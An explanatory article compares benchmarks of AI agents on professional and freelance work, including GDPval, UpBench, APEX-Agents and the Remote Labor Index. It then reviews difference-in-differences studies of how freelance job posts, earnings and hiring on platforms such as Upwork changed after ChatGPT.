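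OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and gave no reason. Models already win or tie four times in five on GDPval, so it has little room left to show progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists other tests of professional work instead, including AutomationBench, where the model scored 41.4 percent, up from 18.1 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain on OpenAI's internal design tasks was much smaller, from 47.4 to 50.0 percent.

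In December 2026, OpenAI's economists used GDPval in *The demand for frontier intelligence* to study whether businesses turn to stronger models more often in the kinds of work where those models have improved most. They found that GPT-5.6 beat GPT-5.5 overall, but by more in some departments than in others. Across 19 departments, larger gains were correlated with faster growth in use, with a coefficient of 0.34. With so few departments, a correlation that strong would appear by chance about 15 percent of the time if there were no connection. GDPval gains are therefore a poor guide to which departments will use AI more.

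### SWE-Lancer: programming jobs with real payouts

OpenAI had already built a test closer to freelancing, SWE-Lancer, which consists of more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork for which clients had paid a total of $1 million. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of research on agents, describes two kinds of task in the test. In the coding tasks, some of which paid as much as $32,000, the model has to fix a bug or build a feature. In the managerial tasks, it picks one of several proposals for solving a problem.

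Engineers wrote tests that run the finished software from start to finish, and experienced engineers verified each test three times. The code is graded only on whether it passes, so nobody has to judge whether it looks professional. For the managerial tasks, the right answer is the proposal that the original manager chose.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, passed 26.2 percent of the coding tasks and 44.9 percent of the managerial ones. The tasks it passed had paid about $403,000 in total. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because a model can pick the right proposal by luck but can't write working software that way.

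The 2025 SWE-Lancer result is out of date. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra lists six coding scores, none for SWE-Lancer. On one of the six tests, a set of OpenAI's own database migration tasks, Astra scored 63.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 42.7 percent. Models have clearly become better programmers since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these scores can't be converted into a share of SWE-Lancer's original $1 million.

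A follow-up, *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), describes more than 1,100 freelance-style coding tasks that a program can grade, which makes it cheap to test many models. It gives an average price of about $306 and a total value of about $1.6 million, but 1,100 tasks at that price would total only about $340,000, so the dollar values may be unreliable.

Code can pass every test and still not satisfy the client, for example because it is hard for the next programmer to change. But a client who needs a broken payment button fixed may care only that it works. Programming is therefore one of the few kinds of freelance work in which a client can check the most important part of a delivery quickly and cheaply.

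### UpBench: an agent alone and an agent with a freelancer

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Upwork's own test, uses 322 simple jobs that clients had posted and paid for at a fixed price with a single milestone. The jobs include data entry, lead generation, translation, financial planning, engineering and web development.

Experienced Upwork freelancers turned each job post into a rubric, a list of 5 to 20 requirements that a grader can mark as met or not met. One client, for example, wanted six advantages and three disadvantages of a product, each under 42 characters. The freelancers labelled each requirement critical, important or optional, and listed mistakes to avoid. Freelancers also graded the deliverables, and a job counted as complete only if its deliverable met every critical and important requirement.

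The agent first worked alone. If it failed, a freelancer explained what was wrong with the work, requirement by requirement, and the agent used the comments to revise it. The freelancer didn't do any of the work.

| Model | Jobs passed alone | Jobs passed after one round of feedback | Retried jobs that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
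| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

After one round of expert feedback listing their mistakes, the agents succeeded on about one in five of the jobs they retried. They did not retry every failed job, so the totals in the middle column are minimums.

Some of the rescued UpBench jobs might have passed on a second attempt without the freelancer's feedback, since agents are inconsistent and the researchers didn't test a group that simply tried again. On APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of professional work, for example, GPT-5.2 passed 23.0 percent of tasks on a single attempt but 40.0 percent at least once in eight attempts.

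Results varied a lot by category. With feedback, Claude Sonnet 4's pass rate rose from 68 to 84 percent in web, mobile and software development and from 51 to 61 percent in writing, but only from 21 to 27 percent in administrative support. Its pass rate in translation rose from 17 to 33 percent, but that was just two more passes out of 12 jobs. The low scores in administrative support and translation are surprising because language models seem so well suited to that work. One possible reason is that the agents had few tools. They could read text attachments and save files but couldn't search the web, while the most common attachments included photographs and other images.

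Yi and colleagues also worked out when a freelancer's help is worth paying for. If a finished job is worth V to the client, and a method costs c and succeeds with probability s, the client can expect to gain

E = s × V − c

Suppose a freelancer charges $10 to review an agent's work and the agent costs almost nothing. With Claude Sonnet 4's success rates, the review raises the chance of success by 11.4 percentage points, so it pays for itself if the job is worth more than $10 / 0.114, or about $88. Suppose another freelancer would do the whole job for $60 and succeed 95 percent of the time. Hiring her is better than using the agent with a review if the job is worth more than about $114, because the extra $50 raises the chance of success by another 43.8 percentage points.

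So the agent alone is best for the least valuable jobs, the freelancer alone for the most valuable, and the two together for those in between. These prices are invented, and the middle range shifts as models improve. The formula also leaves out any loss to the client beyond the fee when a job fails. That may be fair for a list of sales leads, but a mistake in a tax return can cost far more than the price of preparing it.

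Patwardhan and colleagues did a similar calculation for GDPval, assuming that a professional checks the AI's work and redoes it if necessary. A professional took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to check the AI's version. GPT-5 took about 5 minutes, 90 times faster than a person, but its success rate was 39 percent, so redoing the failures added an expected 246 minutes per task. The expected total was 360 minutes, only 1.12 times faster than a professional working without AI.

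At a success rate of 80 percent, the same formula gives about 194 minutes, roughly half the time the work takes without AI. Checking would take up more than half of those 194 minutes. A freelancer working this way could charge less or earn more per hour, but she can't cut her time much further unless she checks less.

A freelancer may gain more by using the agent for parts of a job than by asking it for a finished deliverable. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a researcher at Scale AI, recommended this in *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026). She said agents could complete parts of projects but rarely whole ones, and that a 30-minute task might take 10 minutes with an agent's help. In June 2026, when she said this, the record on the Remote Labor Index was 4.17 percent. It rose nearly tenfold by November, so her view that agents can't replace a freelancer on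 a whole project has become outdated faster than her advice to use them as assistants.

Upwork has a commercial interest in combining agents with freelancers, because it earns fees when clients hire people. But its results suggest only a modest benefit from freelancers' feedback. The models it tested are now well over a year old, and a new run with current ones would show whether better agents make more use of an expert's comments, or whether comments can't fix the jobs they still fail.

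### Tests in which the agent has to find the information

Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert contractors, has built several tests of professional work. *The AI Productivity Index* (APEX; Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 400 cases from investment banking, management consulting, corporate law and primary care medicine. GPT-5 had the highest score, 67.0 percent.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 480 tasks that require files from simulated workplaces. To create these files, Mercor had teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spend 5 to 10 days on a realistic client project. They sent each other emails, built spreadsheets and wrote reports, with one expert playing the client. This produced 33 workplaces with an average of 166 files each. In one task, the agent has to work out a company's price-to-earnings ratio by finding the share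 price in a valuation model and the earnings in the annual accounts. Choosing the wrong version of either gives the wrong answer.

The experts estimated that a task takes 1.8 hours on average. Most tasks need only a message in reply, and just 58 require a new or edited file. Each task has about four criteria, and an agent that misses any of them fails the task. Gemini 3 Flash grades the tasks, and its grades matched those of human experts on 98.5 percent of individual criteria. Checking these criteria is much easier for an automated judge than deciding whether a client would accept an animation. Gemini 3 Flash also came first in the test, but in a check of 84 criteria it had wrongly passed its own work only once.

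Gemini 3 Flash had the top score in January 2026, at 24.0 percent. GPT-5.2 was one point behind, too small a gap to show which model was better. With partial credit, Gemini 3 Flash would have scored 39.5 percent. When it tried every task eight times, it passed all eight attempts on only 13.4 percent of tasks. Consistency matters more than the average score to an employer who doesn't want to check every answer. Several generations of models have followed, so these scores are a baseline, not a measure of current models.

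*Apodex 1.1* (2026), an AI developer's paper about its own agent, describes GDPval as a test of the quality of a finished product and APEX-Agents as a test of sustained work across many files. Mercor's tests also differ in how they measure success. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which Mercor built with the finance company Ramp, ranks models by the average share of criteria they meet, so an incomplete answer can still earn credit.

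SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, published a harder test, *GDPx*, in November 2026. It covers 206 tasks in 11 fields, and the best model scored 12 percent (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task in which a model has to search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Kan and colleagues chose fields in which they expect AI to earn the most money soon, such as chip design and trading. Few of the tasks resemble the jobs that a small business owner would order on Fiverr.

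Even with the right files, an agent can miss something that the client didn't know to ask about. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work from a company that supplies data to AI developers, gives the example of Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to sell it. She asks whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. An agent correctly told her that both dates would meet the residence requirement for a large tax break. But it didn't mention, as a good tax adviser would have, that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, which would matter a great deal if the sale fell through.

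*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an earlier round of Epoch AI's tests on its own office work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65 percent of the rubric. The same models passed 17.9 and 20.8 percent of projects on the Remote Labor Index. The tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But partial credit probably accounts for some of the gap, because an agent could meet two-thirds of the requirements on every task without finishing any of them.

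### Why GPT-5 did well on one test and badly on another

GPT-5 took part in several of these tests, which makes it possible to compare them without changing the model.

| Test | Typical assignment | Requirement for success | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office task, median 5 hours | At least as good as the professional's version, or better if ties don't count | 39.0% |
| UpBench | Simple fixed-price freelance job | Every critical and important requirement met | 19.6% |
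| APEX-Agents | Question about a large set of files, average 1.8 hours | Every criterion met | 18.3% |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance project, median 11.5 hours | As good as the professional's version and acceptable to a reasonable client | 1.7% |

Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that AI was approaching the quality of human experts, while agents fail at 97 percent of remote work according to *Beyond the Hype*, from the United Nations University. GPT-5's results fit both descriptions, as it won about 39 percent of its comparisons on GDPval but completed only four of 240 projects on the Remote Labor Index.

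Task length can't account for most of this gap, although Patwardhan and colleagues found that models win less often on longer tasks. If GPT-5 had a 39 percent chance of getting through 5 hours of work and its mistakes were spread evenly over time, its chance of getting through 11.5 hours would be 0.39 to the power of 2.3, or about 11 percent. That is more than six times its actual score. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents do no worse on projects that take people longer. GPT-5 also scored less than half as much on APEX-Agents as on GDPval, even though APEX-Agents has the shortest assignments of the tests with known task lengths.

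The pass mark doesn't explain the gap either. Both tests compare the AI's deliverable with a professional's, and losing on GDPval often meant only that the professional's version was better. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing deliverables, 29 percent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". In another 23 percent, they thought GPT-5 should have won, and the remaining 48 percent or so rated the work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. If GPT-5 lost 61 percent of the comparisons, about 18 percent of its deliverables (0.61 × 0.29) were unfit for use. Grading GDPval by whether a client could use the work would therefore raise GPT-5's score and widen the gap.

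The pass mark matters more on UpBench and APEX-Agents, where an agent fails a task if it misses one requirement. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5 met an average of 32.9 percent of the criteria but completed only 18.3 percent of the tasks.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index probably differ most in the kind of deliverable they require. The median GDPval task comes with one file and requires one file back, often a document, spreadsheet or presentation. One Remote Labor Index project, an apartment redesign, comes with 12 files and requires several drawings, images and a 3D model that have to match.

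GPT-5 had trouble with visual work even on GDPval. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86 percent of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The researchers then told it to turn each page into an image and inspect the image before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of presentations with serious errors fell to 64 percent, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Inspecting an image of a page can reveal text that runs off the edge, but a misshapen wall in a 3D model is harder to find that way.

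The Remote Labor Index also leaves out content writing and related work that GPT-5 was good at, while GDPval includes a lot of writing and analysis. The original Remote Labor Index set-up, with its one-hour limit, may have kept GPT-5 from passing a few more projects. But GPT-5.2, a newer model, still passed only 2.5 percent, so more time and better software probably wouldn't have raised GPT-5's pass rate much.

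Both tests supply complete briefs, so missing context can't explain the gap. It does help explain GPT-5's lower score on APEX-Agents, where the agent has to search for the facts. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context directly by cutting GDPval's requests to 42 percent of their original length, removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

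### Similar progress at different levels

Scores have risen on every test with results from several dates, including tests unrelated to freelancing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks from the company's own AI research. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success still depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

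Progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index may be more alike than it looks in percentage points. Between October 2025 and the summer of 2026, the best GDPval score rose by about 32 percentage points and the best Remote Labor Index score by 13. This comparison is misleading because when a model fails nearly every task, a small improvement turns few failures into passes. The odds of success (passes divided by failures) partly correct for this, and they rose about fourfold on GDPval and about sevenfold on the Remote Labor Index. Both figures are rough, since OpenAI may have changed its grading and the Remote Labor Index researchers improved their set-up.

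There is much less agreement about how much work agents can already do. In the second half of 2026, the best scores ranged from 12 percent on GDPx to about 80 percent on GDPval, with 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Part of this spread is deliberate, because a test that every model passes is useless to developers and the makers of new tests therefore look for tasks that current models fail. While writing tasks for APEX-Agents, Mercor's experts could try them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them in response. Low scores on a test like that show that hard tasks still exist, but not how common they are among the jobs clients post.

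The tests can give conflicting impressions of how well AI does even a single kind of work. The Remote Labor Index left out writing because AI was already good at it, yet on UpBench, GPT-5 working alone passed only 14 percent of the writing jobs, and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 51 percent. Many of those jobs had strict rules about length, format or content, and one important mistake was enough to fail. A client willing to fix a word count herself might have accepted many of the texts that failed.

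## What economists measured on freelance platforms after ChatGPT

Many clients accepted AI writing years before researchers ran tests like these. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and over the next eight months job posts for writing on one large freelance platform fell about 30 percent relative to posts for data entry, audio and video work. Economists have since studied millions of posts and contracts to find out how much work freelancers lost to AI, who lost it, and whether clients now care more about price. They can't observe the same market without ChatGPT, so they compare work a chatbot can do with work it can't.

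### How the comparison works

Suppose a platform had 1,000 writing posts a week before November 2022 and 700 afterwards. ChatGPT may not have caused the whole 30 percent drop, because clients may also have been spending less on freelancers in general. Video editing can serve as a comparison, since ChatGPT couldn't edit video. If video posts fell 10 percent over the same period, writing posts would presumably have fallen 10 percent without ChatGPT, to 900. The estimated effect of ChatGPT is the remaining drop from 900 to 700, or 22 percent.

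Economists call this method difference-in-differences. They usually work with logarithms and fit an equation such as

log(posts) = a + b × exposed + c × after + d × exposed × after

Here "exposed" is 1 for writing and 0 for video, and "after" is 1 once ChatGPT is available and 0 before. The coefficient b is the difference between writing and video before ChatGPT, c is the change shared by both, and d is the extra change in writing. In the example, d is log(0.7) − log(0.9), or about −0.25, which converts to a fall of 22 percent.

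The method assumes that writing and video editing work would have kept following the same trend without ChatGPT. Researchers can't check this directly, but they can check whether the two followed the same trend beforehand. The method also assumes that ChatGPT didn't affect video editing. The estimate would be too large if clients used their savings on writing to buy extra videos, and too small if AI also took some of the video work.

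### Job posts for writing, coding and design

For *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) collected about 1.39 million job posts, dated July 2021 to July 2023, from a large platform they don't name. They used a program to group the posts by the skills clients had listed, and studied eight of the groups. They chose data entry, audio services and video services as the comparison because they expected AI to affect them less.

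Relative to the three comparison categories, job posts fell 30 percent for writing, 21 percent for software, app and web development, and 10 percent for engineering in the eight months after ChatGPT's release. The estimated overall fall was 21 percent. The researchers made the same comparison for the image generators Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2, and found that posts fell 18 percent for graphic design and 16 percent for 3D modelling.

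The results depend a good deal on the comparison group. Data entry is an odd choice to represent work that AI can't do, since posts for it fell by roughly a fifth after ChatGPT's release. Video's share of all posts rose from 2.9 to 3.9 percent, while data entry's stayed at about 8.6 percent and writing's fell from 10.0 to 7.9 percent. Writing fell 22 percent relative to data entry, but 42 percent relative to video. Software, app and web development fell 5 percent relative to data entry and 29 percent relative to video. These ratios leave out the adjustments in the researchers' models, but they suggest that the evidence of a decline was much firmer for writing than for programming.

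Demirci and colleagues also used Google searches to estimate how aware people were that ChatGPT could do a given kind of work. Job posts fell more for the kinds of work that people often searched for together with "ChatGPT". A one-standard-deviation increase in search interest went with 8 percent fewer posts. A general slump in freelancing wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

In *Who is AI replacing?*, the published version of the study, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) add that freelancers faced more competition for the remaining exposed jobs, which were more complex and offered higher pay. As with Fiverr's spending per buyer, the average can rise because the lowest-paid jobs disappear, even if the price of a given job doesn't rise.

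A second study found a similar drop on a platform that was growing. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than 3 million posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 groups of related skills. The model GPT-4o then labelled each group, and the researchers reviewed the labels and overruled the ones they found unconvincing. They based the labels on what AI could do in November 2022:

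- Work is substitutable if a non-expert with a language model could do it about as well as an expert. This covers 12 groups, mostly in writing and translation.
- Work is complementary if it still needs an expert, but a language model could cut the expert's time by at least half. This covers 59 groups, many of them in programming.
- The other 45 groups count as unaffected and serve as the comparison.

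Posts for substitutable work, such as writing and translation, fell 7 percent after ChatGPT's release while posts for unaffected work grew. This left substitutable work 25 percent below where it would otherwise have been, with much of the gap due to missed growth. Complementary work as a whole showed no clear change. One of the researchers, Pamela Mishkin, worked at OpenAI but took part in a personal capacity.

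The averages combine kinds of work that changed very differently. Posts for writing "About Us" pages fell 59 percent, and posts for translation between Western European languages fell 23 percent. In the complementary groups, posts for machine learning rose 24 percent, and posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled. Freelancers who could build with the new technology gained, but there is no reason to think they were the ones who had been writing "About Us" pages.

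Posts for substitutable work fell most for jobs that clients expected to take up to three weeks, dropping 25 percent relative to the comparison group. The estimated declines for longer jobs were between 6 and 13 percent, all too uncertain to rule out zero. The margins of error are wide enough that short jobs may not have fared worse than long ones, though it would make sense for clients to try a chatbot first on a small job with little at stake.

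Teutloff and colleagues also looked at the level of experience clients asked for. In substitutable work, demand for novices, intermediate freelancers and veterans all fell. In complementary work, only demand for novices clearly fell, by about 15 percent. The researchers suggest that companies' own junior staff became more productive with AI and no longer needed outside help.

### Jobs and earnings on Upwork

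A count of posts doesn't measure what freelancers earned, and on the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, as few as a quarter of posts led to a hire. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared people in writing, proofreading and copyediting with people in less affected occupations. They analyzed designers separately because image generators had already affected their work.

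After ChatGPT's release, writers' monthly jobs fell by 2 percent and their earnings by 5.2 percent relative to the comparison group, according to the study. Designers' jobs and earnings fell by almost the same amounts, 2.1 and 5.2 percent, after the release of DALL-E 2 and Midjourney in 2022.

The 2 percent figure is probably much too low because of how the researchers handled months without work. In any given month, more than four in five freelancers started no job. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers used a similar function that accepts zeros, but with so many zeros its results can't be read as percentages. Their other estimates imply a bigger drop. The chance of starting any job in a month fell by 1.2 percentage points, which they put at about 10 percent of its earlier level, and writers who did find work started 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Combining the two gives 0.90 × 0.953 ≈ 0.86,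 or about 14 percent fewer jobs. The drop is about 11 percent if the starting point is instead 18 percent, the average chance of working in their data. Either figure fits better with the fall in writing posts on the other platforms.

The fall in jobs held up in several checks. Hui and colleagues matched freelancers with similar work histories, education, ratings and hourly rates, which generally strengthened the result. They also compared writers with themselves in the same months of the previous year, to check that the fall wasn't seasonal. The estimate for earnings is less certain. Without adjustments for each freelancer's ratings and recent work, it shrinks to 3.5 percent, and the margin of error includes zero.

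A good reputation did not protect freelancers in the study. Among writers, those with Upwork's "Top Rated" badge lost more than those without it, as did those with higher success rates or hourly rates. The pattern was less consistent among designers. The badge made no clear difference for them, but those with high past earnings lost more. Top freelancers also had more jobs to lose, and the researchers' scale doesn't fully adjust for that, so the study is better evidence that they were not spared than that they were hit hardest.

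Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, in which the researchers explain their results for general readers, suggests that AI lets less experienced freelancers produce work close to that of the best, so clients have less reason to pay extra for a strong reputation. But the study has no data on who used AI, and Hui and colleagues mention other possible explanations. The best freelancers may have been doing the kinds of jobs AI could replace most easily. They also charged more per job and didn't significantly lower their prices after the new tools appeared, which may have sent some clients to cheaper alternatives.

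### Do clients now choose by price?

If AI makes an inexperienced translator's work nearly as good as a veteran's, a client has little reason to pay more for the veteran. Economists call this the commoditization of labor. Buyers choose a commodity, such as wheat of a given grade, almost entirely by price because one seller's is as good as another's. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) look for signs of commoditization on Upwork.

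The researchers collected all 201,857 searchable profiles in March 2026 and kept the 49,610 freelancers who had started at least one contract in 2022 and listed a category of work. These freelancers account for 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. The researchers gave each category an exposure score from an earlier study by Eloundou and colleagues. The score is the share of an occupation's tasks that someone with a language model could do at least twice as fast without losing quality. Translation has the highest score, 0.80, while writing has about 0.6, accounting 0.20 and audio production 0.

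After ChatGPT's release, the number of contracts fell by about 7 percent for freelancers in the most exposed category relative to those in an unexposed one. From April 2025 to March 2026, the gap was 9.6 percent. The true declines are probably somewhat larger, because here, too, many freelancers had no contracts in a typical quarter and the researchers' scale understates the change.

#### Measuring the weight of price and skill

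Siddiq and Zhang couldn't ask clients why they hired someone. Instead they built a model that predicts how many contracts each freelancer wins in a quarter from four kinds of information:

1. self-presentation, which includes the profile title, description, skill tags and country
2. credentials, such as education, earlier jobs and a portfolio
3. reputation, which covers past contracts, ratings, written feedback and badges
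4. the posted hourly rate

The first three are signals of skill, which the researchers call human capital. Much of this information is text, so a language model converts it into long lists of numbers, with similar profiles getting similar numbers. The researchers fit the prediction model separately for each quarter, and it explains about a third of the variation in contracts.

The researchers use Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit, to divide a prediction among the kinds of information behind it. Suppose the average freelancer wins 2 contracts in a quarter. The model predicts 3 for one translator given only her profile, 2.2 given only her hourly rate, and 3.4 given both. Her profile adds 1 contract if it comes first and 1.2 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 1.1. Her rate adds 0.2 or 0.4, for an average of 0.3. Together they add 1.4, the difference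 between her prediction and the average freelancer's 2 contracts. The researchers use four kinds of information and run the model on all 16 possible combinations.

They then use each contribution as the outcome in a difference-in-differences comparison.

| Most exposed category compared with an unexposed one | Since ChatGPT's release | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | −7.0% | −9.6% |
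| Contribution of the three skill signals | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of the hourly rate | +1.1% | +1.8% |

Siddiq and Zhang interpret this as clients valuing skill less and price more. The skill signals weakened by similar amounts, 2.8 percent for self-presentation, 2.4 percent for credentials and 2.9 percent for reputation. Other prediction models and another way of turning text into numbers gave similar results.

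The 7.8 percent is how much the information in exposed freelancers' profiles lowered their predicted number of contracts, compared with before. It doesn't mean that clients gave skill 7.8 percent less weight, because a profile also shows what kind of work someone does. If clients need fewer translators, "Japanese translator" in a profile starts to predict fewer contracts, even if the remaining clients care about a translator's experience as much as ever. The researchers acknowledge that the total decline follows mechanically from the fall in demand, and put more emphasis on price moving the other way.

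The result for price has a similar problem. The main version of the model uses one formula for every category in a given quarter, so a dollar on the hourly rate counts the same for a translator as for a photographer. The contribution of price can still rise for translators, for example if clients in all categories start to prefer cheaper freelancers and translators charge less than average. That shift would not be specific to work that AI can do. This may not matter much in practice, because a model that can treat categories differently produced nearly the same increase.

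#### Two more direct tests

Siddiq and Zhang also tested commoditization in ways that don't depend on the average contributions. If clients see freelancers as more interchangeable, those with strong profiles should lose some of their lead over those with weak ones, especially in exposed categories. The gap in demand between the top and bottom halves did narrow, by an extra 6.2 percent in the most exposed category and by 10.3 percent in the final year.

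Demand should also shift from expensive freelancers to cheaper ones. The estimated shift toward the cheaper half was 3.2 percent over the whole period, too small to distinguish from chance, and 7.9 percent in the final year. If clients had started to treat a high price as a sign of quality after losing faith in profiles, demand would have moved toward the expensive freelancers instead.

The test based on strong and weak profiles may overstate the change. Siddiq and Zhang measure demand as log(1 + contracts), which makes the same percentage loss look bigger for a busy freelancer. A drop from 10 contracts to 9 counts as 0.095, while a drop from an average of 0.5 contracts to 0.45 counts as about 0.035. Freelancers with strong profiles were much busier to begin with, so the gap would have narrowed even if both groups had lost 10 percent. This should affect the price test less, because the expensive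 freelancers were only slightly more likely to have strong profiles.

The researchers also ran a placebo test, shuffling the exposure scores among the 102 categories of work 2,000 times and repeating the analysis each time. If random scores often produced results as large as the real ones, the real ones could easily be luck. For the narrowing gap between strong and weak profiles, 35 percent of the shuffles gave an effect at least as large, and for the shift toward cheaper freelancers, 41 percent did. In the final year, the figures were 17 and 12 percent. Both effects appeared together in 4.4 percent of shuffles for the whole period and 0.5 percent for the final year. The evidence for commoditization is therefore suggestive and rests mostly on several weak results that are in the same direction and grow over time.

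Siddiq and Zhang observed a change in who gets hired. Even if clients have become more sensitive to price, the study doesn't show that prices fell. It recorded each freelancer's posted rate only once, in March 2026. It also has actual hourly pay for some contracts, but that pay varied by only about $8 around each freelancer's own average, while posted rates varied by $46 between freelancers. Freelancers who lose work to cheaper rivals may lower their rates later or leave.

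#### Written applications

AI can also weaken a signal of skill by making it easy to fake. Freelancers once showed that they had read a client's post and wanted the job by spending half an hour adapting a cover letter to it. If AI can adapt the letter in seconds, every applicant can send one, and it no longer helps the client choose. According to Siddiq and Zhang, Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) reports that AI reduced the advantage applicants gained from customizing their letters. Siddiq and Zhang also describe a study by Cui, Dias and Ye of an AI cover-letter tool on an online labor market, where letters became more tailored to the job but tailoring did less to win a reply.

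This could explain why a well-written profile is now worth less. It can't so easily explain the declines in the value of education, work history and ratings, which a chatbot can't supply. Siddiq and Zhang take these declines as a sign of a broader cause than easier writing. But the same declines would appear if clients needed fewer writers and translators, because past contracts and degrees also show what kind of work someone does.

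### Explanations other than AI

Online freelancing grew during the pandemic, and a return to normal may explain some of the later decline but can't easily explain the main results. Work exposed to AI fell by 21 percent relative to comparison work on the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, where the comparison work shrank, and by 25 percent on the one that Teutloff and colleagues studied, where it grew. In Hui and colleagues' data, designers lost work after the image generators appeared, and writers lost work after ChatGPT appeared several months later. A general slump would have had to reach each group just as AI tools that could do its work became available.

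It is more difficult to rule out a slump that hit writing harder than video for a reason other than ChatGPT. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together before ChatGPT. They roughly did in Teutloff and colleagues' data, which go back to January 2021. Demirci and colleagues dropped social media marketing, search engine optimization and statistical analysis because those groups had already been moving differently, and report that including them makes little difference. They also left out blockchain work, which suffered from a downturn in its own industry. In Siddiq and Zhang's data, the contribution of price had already shifted before ChatGPT, by about a seventh as much as it did afterward.

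#### Freelancers who change category

Hui and colleagues classified freelancers by profiles they saw only in April 2023, and Siddiq and Zhang by profiles they saw only in March 2026, so some freelancers may have chosen their category after ChatGPT's release. For example, a translator who lost clients may have started to call herself a marketing consultant. Studies of job posts avoid this problem because they classify the work instead of the person.

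Siddiq and Zhang argue that translators rarely move into marketing, and that such moves would make their estimates too small because a struggling translator's losses would be counted under marketing. But the estimates could also be too large if the translators who adapted best moved, because their contracts would improve marketing's results and only the less successful would remain in translation.

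#### People missing from the data

Siddiq and Zhang's data leave out freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026. If more translators than photographers did so, the real losses in translation were larger than the data show. The sample also leaves out new freelancers, because it includes only people who had a contract in 2022. If newcomers with AI tools took over some translation work, established translators would lose contracts even if clients ordered as many translations as before. The fall in job posts shows that newcomers can't explain the whole loss, but the data on posts end in 2023.

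Clients can also leave the platform, for example to hire the same writer directly. Teutloff and colleagues found that web traffic to the platform they studied stayed about the same around ChatGPT's release, so it is unlikely that many clients left suddenly in the first months. Departures over three years are harder to rule out. If the clients who cared most about quality left Upwork, the remaining ones would look more interested in price even if none had changed their preferences. Siddiq and Zhang can't follow individual clients, so they can't tell this apart from a change in how clients choose.

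#### Short windows

Hui and colleagues had five months of data after ChatGPT's release, Demirci and colleagues eight, and Teutloff and colleagues ten. Clients may have been trying ChatGPT in those months because it was new, and could have gone back to freelancers if the results disappointed them. Brookings notes that the losses were still growing when the data ended. The larger gap that Siddiq and Zhang found in 2025 and 2026 suggests that clients generally did not go back. But over a longer period, factors other than AI are more likely to have contributed to the gap between fields such as translation and photography.

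### From chatbots to agents

The three earlier studies all end in 2023, when clients had text chatbots and image generators. Siddiq and Zhang's data continue to March 2026, when the highest score on the Remote Labor Index, which excludes content writing, was still about 4 percent. So freelancers lost a noticeable share of their writing and translation work to AI that could complete almost none of the larger projects in that test.

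It is risky to extend these estimates to agents, and one reason is that the studies don't agree on which work AI affects.

| Kind of work | Demirci and colleagues | Teutloff and colleagues | Siddiq and Zhang's exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Exposed; posts fell 30% | Substitutable | 0.62 for most writing |
| Translation | Left out, because Google Translate had already changed it | Substitutable; posts fell 23% for Western European languages | 0.80 |
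| Software and web development | Exposed; posts fell 21% | Mostly complementary; no clear change across all complementary work | 0.05 for software, 0.31 for web developers |
| Graphic design | Exposed to image generators; posts fell 18% | Unaffected, and part of the comparison group | 0.00 |

The researchers all classify writing as exposed to AI, and the losses are clearest there. They disagree about design and programming, partly because they have different tools in mind. ChatGPT couldn't generate images when OpenAI released it, so Teutloff and colleagues had a reason to treat graphic design as unaffected, but clients could already get images from Midjourney. If those images replaced some designers' work, the comparison group was also losing work to AI, and the estimated loss for writers is too small.

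The problem is worse in the most recent data. Siddiq and Zhang scored what a language model could do without tools. Logo design scored zero, yet logos were among the first projects that agents completed successfully on the Remote Labor Index. Back-end programming scored 0.05, although agents that write and run code have become much better at it. If agents have taken work from designers and programmers since 2025, those losses become part of the study's baseline for normal market conditions, which shrinks the measured gap between translators and everyone else.

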